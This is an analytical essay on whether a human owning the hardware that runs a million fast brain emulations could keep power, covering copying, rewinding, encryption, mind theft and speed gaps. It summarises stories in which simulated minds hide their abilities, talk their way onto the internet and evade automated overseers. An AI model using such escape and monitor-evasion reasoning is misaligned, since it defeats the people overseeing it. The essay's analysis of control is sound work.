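# Whether societies of brain emulations would be stably unequal, and what could keep the owner of their hardware in power

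## What is being asked, and the assumptions behind it

A whole-brain emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain, close enough to the original that it behaves as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain, work out which cells connect to which and how each responds to its neighbours, and run the resulting model on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) compared this to moving a program onto a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Hanson called an emulation an "upload" and later an "em".

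*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the brain because the same causes are at work inside it. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model will probably make one up, while an emulation would remember, or report that it didn't. So anyone who runs emulations is dealing with people, who have grudges and friends and can be inventive in situations nobody planned for.

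Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no team has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal, and the largest piece of human brain with its connections mapped is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The largest complete map so far, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. A working emulation also requires more than a map. In 2026 the company Eon Systems said that it had "uploaded" a fly. Two weeks later, a team at the University of Washington got a model of a worm's nervous system to walk a simulated fly body, using the same kind of machine learning to fill the gaps. Eon's own head of engineering conceded, in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the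 company's fly was not a full copy. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes such a simulation as "likely a few decades away". Claims about societies of emulations therefore rest on economic models, comparisons with history and thought experiments.

### What the operator of the machine can do

Emulations run on a substrate, meaning physical computers and their power and cooling. The substrate owner is the person or group that effectively controls it, regardless of legal title, so it could be a thief who holds the passwords rather than a shareholder who can't get into the building. Control of the substrate gives its owner four abilities that ordinary rulers have never had.

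The first assumption is that emulations can be copied. An operator can read out the state of one emulation and write it into a second machine, creating two people who start with the same memories and then diverge. Hanson pointed out that copies need no upbringing or schooling, so an owner can train one emulation for a job and then make a million copies of it. The template is the saved mind from which a set of copies is made, and a lineage is all the copies that descend from one scanned person.

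An emulation's speed ratio is the amount of time it experiences per unit of calendar time. At a ratio of 1,000, it lives through a thousand days in one calendar day. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed up to at least a million times human speed. This is an engineering estimate, because no emulations exist to measure. If it is right, the owner of hardware that runs one emulation at a ratio of 1,000 could choose to run a thousand at human speed instead.

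An operator can also save a snapshot of an emulation, from which the same person can restart at the moment it was saved. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford at least one snapshot every five minutes of experienced time. For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than its owner, that is about three a second by the owner's clock. Snapshots insure the emulation against death, but they also let the owner erase what it has recently learned or decided by restarting it from an earlier snapshot.

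The operator can also stop an emulation without having to find, arrest or overpower it. It might evict an emulation, which means stopping it because it cannot pay for its hardware. Hanson has argued since 1994 that competition among copies would push pay down towards a subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware and energy an emulation needs to keep running. But the operator can just as easily stop an emulation that has paid its bills and displeased the owner.

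Writers who like the prospect of emulations usually assume that the law limits how these abilities can be used. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, by Holden Karnofsky, assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights. The question here is whether anything else would restrain an owner who is not bound by such rights. Answering it doesn't require settling whether emulations are conscious. As Hanson noted, an emulation has to act as if it feels, since it acts as the original brain would. A million emulations that act as if they resent their owner are equally dangerous to him whether or not they feel resentment.

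### One owner, a million emulations

A numerical example makes the arguments easier to follow. In it, one human with an ordinary body and speed of thought controls one data centre, which runs a million emulations at a speed ratio of 1,000.

| Calendar time for the owner | Experienced time for each emulation |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| 10 minutes | about a week |
| 8 hours of sleep | about 11 months |
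| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 week | about 19 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

During one of the owner's days, the million emulations together do about 2.7 million years of thinking and talking. If a dispute with him begins just after he goes to sleep, they have most of a year of their own time to decide what to do about it before he wakes.

On Hanson's assumptions, a million emulations could run in one large data centre. His 1994 essay gives 16 watts for a brain running about 260 times faster than a human one on nanomechanical computers, which existed only as designs. If power rises in proportion to speed, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would need roughly 60 watts, and a million of them would need about 60 megawatts.

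Hanson expects the rulers of emulations to be emulations themselves, running faster than the people they rule. The owner in this case has given up that advantage, which makes it harder for him to stay in power. The case also makes it easier for him by leaving out rival owners, governments and courts until they become relevant to the arguments.

The question also assumes that the emulations do work the owner can't get done any other way. Hanson's scenarios depend on this assumption, since in *The Age of Em* other forms of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a research profile from a careers charity, allows for the possibility that other AI comes first and changes what follows. If an owner had software that could do everything the emulations do, they would have much less reason to keep the emulations or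 to fear a strike.

### Wealth, speed and power

"Unequal" can mean at least three things in such a society: unequal in wealth, in speed of thought, or in power over others. A person can easily have one of these without the other two. Suppose a human investor lives off her shares in the company that rents out the emulations. She is richer than any of them, but she thinks at ordinary speed and couldn't stop a single one. An emulated engineer thinks a thousand times faster than she does, but earns a subsistence wage and has no say over anyone. The data centre's night technician, a human on an ordinary salary, happens to hold the only working administrator's password and could delete the engineer within minutes.

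The difference matters when reading forecasts. Hanson expects the wages of individual emulations to be more equal than wages are today, mainly because nearly all of them would be close to subsistence level. He expects speeds and lifespans to be much less equal, with faster emulations forming higher classes. An economist who measured only pay could find very little inequality in a data centre even if one man had the power to switch off everybody in it.

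The three kinds of inequality affect one another. The rich can buy speed, and whoever controls the hardware sets everyone else's speed and can take their money. But the owner's position is new because of the inequality of power, and whether it would last is mostly a question about power.

### Stable, and lasting by which clock

A society is stably unequal if a few hold lasting power over the many and it returns to that condition after disturbances. An order that has lasted a century without a serious shock may still be unstable, because nothing has tested whether it would recover. In the data centre, relevant disturbances include a strike, a leaked password, a power failure, a cheaper competitor and the death of the owner.

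The last of these shows that whether the society would stay unequal is a separate question from whether its current owner would stay in power. If the owner dies and his deputy has the passwords by the evening, or if an emulated foreman seizes the controls and keeps them for himself, the society remains unequal under a different ruler. An argument that some small group would always end up on top therefore doesn't show that the current owner would stay there.

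A related idea is the singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making order at the highest level that can put down any challenge to it. According to *Economic consequences of AGI*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom thinks only a singleton could stop a society of emulations living at subsistence level from losing its culture to more efficient competitors. A singleton could be a tyrant or a fairly elected world government. The owner of one data centre isn't a singleton as long as somebody outside can cut the power.

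Several writers expect digital societies to be unusually durable. 80,000 Hours reasons that digital people would not die or physically age, so their existence could lock in values for a long time, including, in the worst case, "stable totalitarianism". Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, adds that whoever sets up the virtual environment could keep long-lasting control over the community in it. It is plausible that digital people would not age physically, but their minds may still age. Hanson thinks that emulations would grow too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of subjective experience and would have to retire. At 1,000 times human speed, three centuries take less than four months, so an owner would go through several generations of workers in a year unless he kept starting again from younger saved states.

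How long a tyranny lasts should be measured in both calendar time and experienced time, partly because emulations may run much faster than humans. Hanson guesses, from the pattern of earlier economic eras, that the whole age of emulations might last only a year or two by the calendar, though this is a rough extrapolation from very few cases. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience two calendar years as two thousand years. A tyranny that lasted the whole age would therefore be brief for people outside but span the emulations' entire history.

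The same conversion also makes it much harder for the owner to rule for what he would call a career. To stay in power for thirty calendar years, he has to survive thirty thousand experienced years of other people's plans, about six times the length of recorded history. Ruling for what his subjects would call an age is easy, because it takes little calendar time.

### The two arguments in outline

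The case that the owner's power would be stable runs like this.

1. The owner can stop, slow, restore or alter any emulation in the data centre. (See *What control of the hardware allows, and whether it can be secured*.)
2. No emulation can do the same to the owner. A stronger version concerns stacks of simulations, in which simulated worlds run computers with further worlds inside them. The base level is the lowest one, which runs on physical hardware and is not itself simulated, and its owner can supposedly stop everyone above while nobody above can reach him. (See *Whether owning the lowest simulation level gives lasting power*.)
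3. Nobody outside takes this power away from the owner, or makes it too expensive to use. Rival owners might do either, and so might courts and voters. (See *Competition among copies and among owners* and *Law, votes and the prospects of a more equal order*.)

Therefore, after any disturbance, the owner can put things back as they were.

The case against goes as follows.

1. The owner depends on the emulations, for income and probably also for running and guarding the machines, unless he can copy himself a staff that will never turn on him. (See *Whether an owner could produce loyal enforcers by copying*.)
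2. They think much faster than he does, and can finish a plan before he notices that there is one. (See *Whether a slower owner could dominate faster minds*.)
3. They are numerous and able to organise. At the extreme, a lineage might become a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members accept their own deletion for the group's aims, and deletion is a poor threat against people like that. (See *Eviction, revolt and whether property would be respected*.)

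Therefore, sooner or later, they will act together at a moment when the owner cannot respond in time or cannot do without them.

An older version of the worry about speed and numbers concerns all of humanity rather than one owner. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes how a single upload, once it is fast and easy to copy, could become "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers" that people could not keep up with. But such a population still needs computers to run on, and in the data centre case the owner controls all of them.

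These premises could all be true, so most of the disagreement is about the two steps marked "therefore". An owner who can stop a million people can't necessarily get them to do anything. If he stops them all, he has no income, so he needs to stop only the right few, which means identifying them in time. Emulations who are able to organise may still not do it, because whoever moves first may be deleted or restored to a state saved before they had the idea.

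## What control of the hardware allows, and whether it can be secured

The case so far puts one man in charge of everything in the data centre. In practice, several parties would probably share control, and to decide which of them is the substrate owner, we have to look at what each can do to the emulations.

### Title, possession and administrative control

Suppose a pension fund buys the computers and rents space for them from a hosting company. Nobody at the fund can operate the machines, so it pays a software contractor to do it. The fund has legal title. The hosting company has physical possession, since its staff hold the door keys and look after the power and cooling. The contractor has administrative control, since it has the passwords needed to start, stop, copy and inspect any program on the machines.

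For most purposes the contractor is the substrate owner, even though it owns nothing in the building. It can quickly find and delete a single emulation, but it can't keep the machines running if the hosting company wants them off. The hosting company can cut the power, but that stops all million emulations at once, because its staff can't tell which machine is running which emulation. The fund can sell the computers, dismiss the contractor or go to court, but courts are slow. If a judge takes a month to make the contractor hand over the passwords, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed will live through about 82 years before the fund gets them.

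In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Chomanski (2022) uses a borrowed definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that she becomes less vulnerable as the number of independent suppliers grows. The three parties in the data centre don't reduce the emulations' vulnerability in this way, because they aren't alternatives to one another. The emulations need both electricity and a cooperative administrator, and losing either would stop them. Divided control would protect them if the operator of a second data centre were willing to take them in, or if nobody could delete an emulation without a second party's consent.

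### What each power requires

Anyone with possession or administrative control of the hardware can stop an emulation without understanding how minds work. Cutting the power is enough. To stop a particular emulation, the owner must also know which program she is, which requires an accurate register. The main limit is that the owner loses her work while she is stopped. If the owner has saved her state, she can be resumed later and feels nothing during the pause. But her colleagues experience about six weeks in one calendar hour, so they will notice her absence.

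To delete an emulated person, the owner of the hardware has to stop her and destroy every saved state from which someone could run her again. One surviving copy on a disk in another country is enough to bring her back, so the owner needs to know where every copy is.

Slowing an emulation requires control over how much processor time each program gets. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson estimates, an owner who halves an emulation's speed frees half of the emulation's hardware and loses half of its work. An emulation who is slowed alone soon notices, because everyone around her talks too fast. If the owner slows all the emulations and every clock they can see by the same factor, they can't detect the change from inside the data centre, but outside information, such as the date on a customer's email, would reveal it.

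To copy an emulation, the owner needs access to its whole stored state and some blank hardware to run the copy on. Copying requires no more understanding of the mind than stopping it does. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher whom Chomanski quotes, lists illicit copying among the "undetectable violations" that emulations could suffer, since the original doesn't feel the copying or lose anything by it. But each copy needs its own hardware and starts with all of the original's opinions, including those about the owner.

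The owner can restore an earlier state only if he has one and knows when the trouble began. If a plot started ten calendar hours ago, restoring a state from nine hours ago brings back a plotter who already has the plot in mind. Resetting the whole data centre to yesterday also discards 2.7 million years of work. If he resets only the plotter, her colleagues remember what she has forgotten and can tell her. In Hanson's scenario, emulations want reliable records of their own copying history, which would help them notice such gaps in their memories.

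Reading what an emulation writes or says is ordinary surveillance, because every word passes through the owner's computers. Reading what she thinks is much harder. He has a complete file of her brain's state, but a list of synapse strengths contains no line about a strike on Thursday. Hanson suggests that one emulation could read the surface of another's mind if matching areas of their brains were put into matching states, which would require a second emulation to do the reading. Without any such technique, the owner could still question a saved copy about what she knew and intended. Attention is the scarce thing in all of this. A million emulations produce far more talk in a day than one human could read in his life, so he needs readers who are as fast as they are, and he has to trust them. (See *Whether an owner could produce loyal enforcers by copying*.)

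Editing a mind's loyalties takes the most knowledge. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine the manager of a simulated world who can "directly adjust an AI's individual psychological parameters". That may be possible with a mind designed to have such parameters, but an emulation comes from a brain scan, which has no separate setting for loyalty. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson allows for only perhaps a thousand useful tweaks, because complex brains remain poorly understood.

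Hanson's 1994 essay mentions a cruder method, which he doesn't recommend. Someone could apply the equivalent of mood-altering drugs, or torture, and rerun the experiment from the same starting point until something worked. This requires trial and error rather than a theory of the brain, and the owner can try as often as he likes because the emulation never remembers earlier attempts. But he still needs a test that distinguishes a loyal emulation from one that has guessed what the test is for. Hanson thinks that if people learned to rebuild minds substantially, the age of emulations would be over and forecasts about it might no longer apply.

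Choosing what an emulation perceives requires good virtual-reality software and control of her inputs, but no knowledge of her brain. The manager in Schwitzgebel and Garza's example can introduce disasters and resurrect the dead. An owner who wants useful work is more constrained because, as Hanson points out, virtual surroundings can be anything for leisure but have to reflect the real facts when people do real work in them. An accountant shown false figures, for example, will produce false accounts. Populating a false world is also expensive, because every convincing character in it has to be an intelligent mind. Hanson also thinks an emulation with no connection to the world at all would probably go mad.

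An owner might get more out of deceiving people occasionally. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, and he expects an emulation in an unusual situation to suspect that she is in one and to behave especially loyally. If the owner stages a fake opportunity to revolt every so often, a real opportunity will look like another fake. This gives him some control over people whose minds he can't read, at the price of running the simulations. (Stacks of simulations raise further questions. See *Whether owning the lowest simulation level gives lasting power*.)

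### What encryption could take from an owner

The owner needs to be able to read and edit emulations to find the few who threaten him and change their minds, but encryption could take away both powers.

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to work on it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley, then chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that engineers could build computers "encrypted all the way down". In practice nobody did, because such machines are less convenient.

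Chip makers have since provided part of this protection. With confidential computing, which Intel, AMD and Nvidia all offered by 2025, a program stays encrypted in memory and only the processor decrypts it, so even an administrator with every password can't read it. The technique protects less against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers reported an attack called TEE.fail that used such access to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected systems. In the pension fund example, confidential computing would work better against the contractor than against the hosting company.

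Other methods depend on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. One is secure multiparty computation, in which several parties run a calculation together without seeing one another's inputs (Garfinkel 2021, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*). If three hosts ran an emulation this way, no host could read the emulation's mind without conspiring with the others, but any of them could still switch off its own machine.

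In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano (2021) proposes protecting digital people by changing their code. He wants them to control their own surroundings and sensations, and to be safe from unauthorised copying and rewinding, even if an adversary has the code. He says this would be very expensive with current cryptography. He expects it to eventually become cheap enough for some digital people, but still expensive.

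Rewinding is hard to prevent because anyone can copy an encrypted file without being able to read it, then run both copies from the same moment. Preventing it requires a count of what has already run that the owner can't reset. The blog post *One-Time Programs* discusses the same problem for encrypted software sent to run on an untrusted computer. Such a program can be limited to a single run only with tamper-resistant hardware or an outside witness.

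| Power | Could encryption take it away? |
|---|---|
| Stopping, slowing, deleting | No, because the emulation still runs on his machines |
| Copying | He can still duplicate the file, but with an outside counter he can't run the duplicate |
| Restoring an earlier state | Only with an outside counter |
| Reading thoughts | Yes |
| Editing | Yes, although he can still damage the file blindly |
| Choosing what she perceives | Partly: her home and body can run inside the encrypted program, but he can still block news from outside |

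Encryption does not protect an emulation from an owner who already has an unencrypted copy. If he scanned or trained the template himself, he can simply run that copy. Encryption therefore protects emulations who arrive as customers with their own keys better than those the owner made himself. A single owner would have to adopt it voluntarily or be forced to.

Cost is also a problem. If running under encryption took ten times as much hardware, an emulation on a subsistence wage would need about ten times the pay, and an unencrypted competitor would get the job. If wages fall to subsistence, as Hanson forecasts, most emulations couldn't afford Christiano's protection unless it became much cheaper or the law required it for everybody.

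### Stolen minds

The owner needs security too, because anyone who copies his files gets his workforce. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates got hold of even one copy of an emulation, she might end up as millions of illicit copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". Torturing an emulation would leave no direct physical evidence. In *The Age of Em* he adds that thieves could expose her secrets and destroy the value of whatever somebody had invested in her. (What the law could do about abuse on private servers comes up in *Law, votes and the prospects of a more equal order*.)

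He proposed two defences in the 1994 essay. Emulations might prefer physical bodies, with "skulls" that destroy their contents on command or if anyone breaks in. And without strong cryptography, they might refuse to travel as data over a communication line. The skull gives an emulation possession of her own hardware, which protects her from owners as well as pirates. She loses less by destroying herself if she has a backup elsewhere, but then a thief can go after the backup. Emulations running in somebody else's data centre have no skulls, so this defence is open only to those who can afford to leave.

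Mind theft might not be very profitable. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that slavery is possible but that low wages remove most of the profit. A slave-owner saves little by not paying an emulation, because he still has to pay for the hardware that her wage would have covered. There are two exceptions. An emulation with long and expensive training may sell her work for well above the cost of running her while investors recover what they spent, and a pirate who spent nothing on training can undercut them. A pirate who also steals time on the hardware has almost no costs.

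At first, a pirate would also have trouble hiding the hardware needed to run an emulation. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used in AI data centres, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Hanson's scenario of millions of secret slaves belongs to a later period, when hardware is far cheaper.

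### Stolen processor time

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether emulation could be catastrophic and which policies would make it safer. They think much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe to them if property rights in processor time are essentially enforceable, but they think it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

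A thief who takes over a thousand servers today gets only the servers, but one with an emulation to run on them could also get a trained workforce at once, without recruiting anybody. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Eckersley said that an emulation could turn 1,000 times the resources into 1,000 times the capacity, because its copies would share a goal and need less management. He also said that groups of emulations that fear each other may have an incentive to attack first. If groups can steal hardware, waiting to be attacked becomes a much worse plan, because a rival's strength could jump overnight at its victim's expense. A group that has to buy its hardware grows only as fast as it can pay, and its rivals have some chance of seeing this happen.

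This is a good argument that theft of processor time would be destabilising. It's a weaker argument that secure property would be safe, since a government or company could legally buy a dangerous number of emulations. Even if secure property in processor time protected humanity, it would leave the emulations in the data centre under the owner's control, because none of them could run on his machines without his consent. The security that Eckersley and Sandberg hope for on humanity's behalf is therefore close to what the case for stable inequality depends on.

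Insecure hardware wouldn't necessarily free anyone. A weakness that let an emulation find processor time beyond her owner's reach would also let a pirate copy her. It would also make the data centre more likely to change hands, and the new owner might be no better. Even secure legal title can be worth little if someone else has the passwords, as happened with the pension fund. Processor time is enforceable property in practice only if the legal owner can regain control quickly, measured in the emulations' time as well as his own.

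### Early arrival and open development

Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research succeeds. Emulation seems safer to them if it comes sooner, while computers are slower. The first emulations would then be few, slow, or both, so the effects would be more gradual and everyone else would have time to adjust.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) generates 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation arrives once computing power, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough. For each, it records which came last and calculates how many emulations a million dollars could run on the day the technology arrived. When computing power comes last, each emulation costs between a million and a billion dollars, and society gets a warning because researchers emulate smaller animals first. When neuroscience comes last,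 the breakthrough can be sudden, and computers are already cheap. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, a million dollars can immediately run several billion emulations or more in about a quarter of scenarios, and at least ten thousand trillion in about a tenth.

The model supports a gradual start if hardware is the last requirement to be met, but a gradual start isn't quite the same as an early one. In Sandberg's scenarios, emulation tends to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience comes last. If it arrives early because the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple to simulate, the first owner could run a great many copies at once. The recommendation works better as advice to speed up neuroscience and scanning so that hardware comes last. In 2015, Eckersley similarly suggested promoting neuroscience aimed at emulation so that the first emulations would run more slowly.

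The model can't establish how likely any of this is. Hardware comes last in 56% of its scenarios with one set of data on computing prices and in 32% with another, and Sandberg describes many of the inputs as his own guesses.

Hanson's 1994 essay argues that delaying emulation would make the outcome more unequal. If computers are already very cheap when the first people are scanned, billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly all the jobs before anyone else can compete. This argument concerns inequality between lineages. An early start would do less to reduce inequality between emulations and whoever owns their hardware.

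Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, because the initial population of emulations would be larger. They call this argument weaker and more dependent on the scenario. It makes sense if scans of many people accumulate before anyone can run them. If scanning comes last, Sandberg's model suggests that a few brains may become the templates for many emulations, which would help anyone who wanted most emulations to be copies of himself. But if neuroscience comes last, after hardware as well as scanning, the result may be the sudden start they warn against in their other argument. To get a larger initial population and avoid a sudden start, scanning has to come first, then neuroscience, then hardware.

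An early start for emulations may no longer be possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports that emulations will probably come in the distant future, if at all, and perhaps after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each early emulation would need 10,000 H100 chips and would run at no more than about five times human speed. A million emulations would need ten billion chips. The first owner would therefore have only a few emulated workers, each extremely expensive, and could keep up with them fairly well.

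Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on security. If people can secure the computers that run emulations, publishing the technology appears to make it safer. If those computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, publishing may make it more dangerous. They find some arguments that the computers can be secured, so they tentatively favour open scientific methods and free software.

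Open software would let more people become owners, which makes a monopoly harder to keep. It would also give anyone who steals a saved mind the program needed to run it. If the software were secret, the thief would have a file he couldn't open. How well the tentative recommendation holds up therefore depends on whether defenders can beat attackers, and the bugs that matter most would be in software nobody has written yet. Open software also wouldn't give emulations the hardware they need to run.

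## Whether a slower owner could dominate faster minds

An owner who can stop any emulation in the data centre still has to decide to do it, and he decides at human speed. In the running example, one human controls a million emulations at a speed ratio of 1,000. If he thinks about a request for a minute, the emulation who made it waits about 17 hours for an answer. If he has to drive half an hour to the building, three weeks pass for the emulations before he arrives.

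Someone who thinks that speed defeats ownership can argue as follows.

1. Between any two of the owner's decisions, the emulations have a long time to think, often months.
2. That is long enough to learn how he behaves, agree on a plan and rehearse it.
3. Once they act, they can finish before he responds.

Therefore the owner will lose control once enough emulations want him to.

Suppose the owner sleeps from eleven to seven, and the emulations run a thousand times faster than he does. By midnight they have had six weeks, and a thousand of them who study him full-time have reread every instruction he ever sent. If they then argue for a month about what to do, that takes up 43 minutes of his night. By seven they have had eleven months. If he asks an awkward question at breakfast, they get 17 minutes to discuss the answer for every second he is willing to wait. If he takes half a minute to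 read it, they get another eight hours to prepare for his next question.

The first premise follows from the speed ratio. The second is less certain, because extra thinking time doesn't bring extra information. The owner sends no messages while he is asleep, so the people studying him spend most of the eleven months on messages they already have.

*That Alien Message*, a story by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), is meant to show how far clever minds could get with very little data. Its humans have an average IQ of 140 on today's scale and live in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens. The aliens send them pictures by making stars flicker, one picture every ten years, and from the first few the humans work out much of the physics of the aliens' world. Later they work out the aliens' psychology while pretending to be stupid. Once the two sides are in contact, the humans need three of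 the aliens' days to talk their way onto the aliens' internet and from there get control of events outside, all without the aliens suspecting anything.

Those three days last half a billion years for the humans, a speed ratio of about 60 billion. At a ratio of 1,000, three days would last about eight years. Yudkowsky also assumes that the humans are cleverer than their owners, that they keep a secret and a common purpose throughout, and that nobody on the other side is looking for a plot. A million emulations of ordinary people could count on none of this. Even eleven months is a long time for a large conspiracy to go without an informer. But emulations would have one advantage over the people in the story, because they would remember being human and already know roughly how the owner's mind works.

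### Work that goes at the world's pace

The third premise fails for anything that has to happen outside the computers. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern considers a room from a Japanese cartoon. A year passes inside the room during one day outside, and the room stays sealed until the year is over. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. A researcher inside who needed a part or a reply to an email might wait most of a year for it, and a group with no outside critics could easily spend the year on a bad idea.

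Gwern explains the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a task gets faster. If a share *p* of the task runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose ordinary people would need 90 days of thinking and talking and 10 days of physical work to take over the data centre. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the emulations finish the thinking and talking in about two hours, but the physical work still takes ten days, so the whole plan goes 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast minds couldn't make it more than ten times faster.

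A robot body wouldn't help a fast emulation much. Hanson calculates that an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would find a body about a millimetre tall natural to control, since smaller limbs move on shorter timescales. But a body that small couldn't move a server, and in a human-sized one she would wait what felt like 17 minutes for her arm to finish a one-second movement. If the dispute comes down to control of a door or a power cable, the emulations could reconsider their plan between the owner's footsteps, but both sides would move at about the same pace and the owner would start in the better position.

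Gwern thinks speed could still be useful to emulations. One of the few good uses for the sealed room is a zero-sum contest in which timing matters a great deal, and a fight for control of a data centre is that kind of contest. Emulations with an internet connection also escape most of the room's disadvantages, because they can look things up, ask outsiders for help and do other work while they wait. If software can reach the controls that matter, they may not need to move anything themselves, and the ten days of physical work may shrink to almost nothing. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for connected emulations than for isolated ones. Even connected emulations would need somebody outside to leave the power on after they had won.

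### Rules that work while the owner sleeps

The owner doesn't have to react quickly if he has decided in advance what will happen. He could arrange for the power to go off whenever a program tries to use a forbidden connection, or whenever he fails to renew his permission by nine in the morning. A circuit breaker that opens in a twentieth of a second would give the emulations only 50 seconds, by their clock, to respond.

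The king in Lem's *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good* has no such arrangement. He is a deposed tyrant living alone on an asteroid, and an engineer gives him a working miniature kingdom in a glass-topped box, with knobs for putting down rebellions and collecting taxes. A year in the box lasts hardly a minute outside. The king works the knobs himself, so if he looks away for one second, his subjects get about six days to themselves. When the engineer returns, centuries have passed in the box. The subjects have escaped and settled the asteroid, and the king now orbits it as its moon.

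Lem wanted to show that perfectly imitated suffering is real suffering, and he never explains how the subjects got out, which is the most important step in any argument about power. The owner in his story has no staff or other defences and lives within reach of his subjects once they escape. A human owner who tried to govern a million fast emulations personally would be in a similar position, but he has little reason to try.

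A standing rule has weaknesses of its own. If the owner revises it once a year, the emulations have a thousand subjective years to look for a case it doesn't cover. A false alarm that stops the whole data centre for one hour also loses about 114,000 years of work, so after a few of them he will be tempted to make the rule less sensitive.

In Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (2008), a billionaire named Daniel Cliff owns a simulated world where he breeds intelligent creatures that can think millions of times faster than he does. He can freeze, slow, rewind and erase them. Since no human could keep watch at that speed, his staff write automatic overseers, called the Thought Police, to steer the creatures' culture and freeze their world whenever a human needs to decide something. The overseers would have stopped an escape through the data link, the route the designers expected, but the creatures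 instead create a small universe and take their computers into it.

No one could do that with known physics, including emulations of human beings. Egan also gives the creatures laboratory equipment in the real world and the ability to redesign their own brains, whereas Hanson expects emulations to remain close to the people they came from. The story is useful because it shows the overseers' mistake, which was to guard only against the escape their makers had imagined.

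A rule that cuts the power unless the owner renews it each morning avoids this mistake, since he doesn't have to foresee any particular plot. He still has to know whether he should renew it, and the emulations can spend the night working to influence what he believes. They no longer need to act before a breaker opens, which takes a twentieth of a second. They would also have good reason to worry about his health, because they would lose power if he became too ill to renew it.

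### Running the emulations more slowly

The owner could close most of the speed gap by running the emulations more slowly. This may reduce output less than expected. If the computing power an emulation needs is proportional to its speed, the same hardware could run a billion emulations at human speed, and they would do as much work each day as the million fast ones.

| Speed ratio | Emulations on the same hardware | Experienced time during the owner's night | Calendar time for ten years of one person's work |
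|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 11 months | about 4 days |
| 100 | 10 million | about 33 days | about 5 weeks |
| 10 | 100 million | about 3 days | 1 year |
| 1 | 1 billion | 8 hours | 10 years |

An owner who runs more emulations at a lower speed can't get sequential work done as quickly. A billion people can answer a billion letters in a morning, but they can't finish a ten-year design in a week if each step depends on the one before. He also has to store a thousand times as many minds. Slowing them down makes their speed less of a problem, but he now has a billion people to watch, which makes their numbers a bigger one.

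How much this matters depends on his rivals. Hanson expects firms to use fast emulations for projects that would otherwise take up much of the time in which the economy doubles, and for races against competitors. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he estimated that an economy of emulations could double roughly every month. In such an economy a ten-year design would be worthless long before anyone finished it, and an owner who ran his workers at human speed would soon have nothing to sell. An owner with no competitors could afford to go slowly. (See *Competition among copies and among owners*.)

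Cliff isn't in that position. When his creatures develop a language that his software can't translate, he freezes their world for six months while linguists work on it. They get nowhere, and he restarts it because rival machines are nearly ready. Later, when the creatures experiment on real matter and his staff can't keep up, he forbids anyone to slow them down, because he wants the results. He can slow or stop their world throughout the story, but eventually chooses not to for commercial reasons.

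Pausing the emulations whenever the owner sleeps would sacrifice less output. He would lose a third of it, and they would no longer live through eleven months while he slept. But they would still live through 22 months during the sixteen hours he is awake, and he can't follow what they are doing then either. To watch them properly, he has to slow them down while he watches, so the more he watches, the less sequential work they get done.

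### Acting on what they write

To watch his emulations, the owner also has to read what they write. At 250 words a minute, he can read 120,000 words in eight hours, about the length of a long novel. A million emulations could write that much in less than a thousandth of a second. If he acts only on what he has read and understood himself, he can use at most 120,000 words of their work a day.

Amdahl's law also applies to the owner of the data centre, who is the slowest part of his own business. Gwern makes a similar point about people who use software. As the software gets faster, the human's share of the total time approaches all of it, so there is more and more money to be made by removing the human. Each decision the owner hands over makes the business more profitable, but he then knows less about it.

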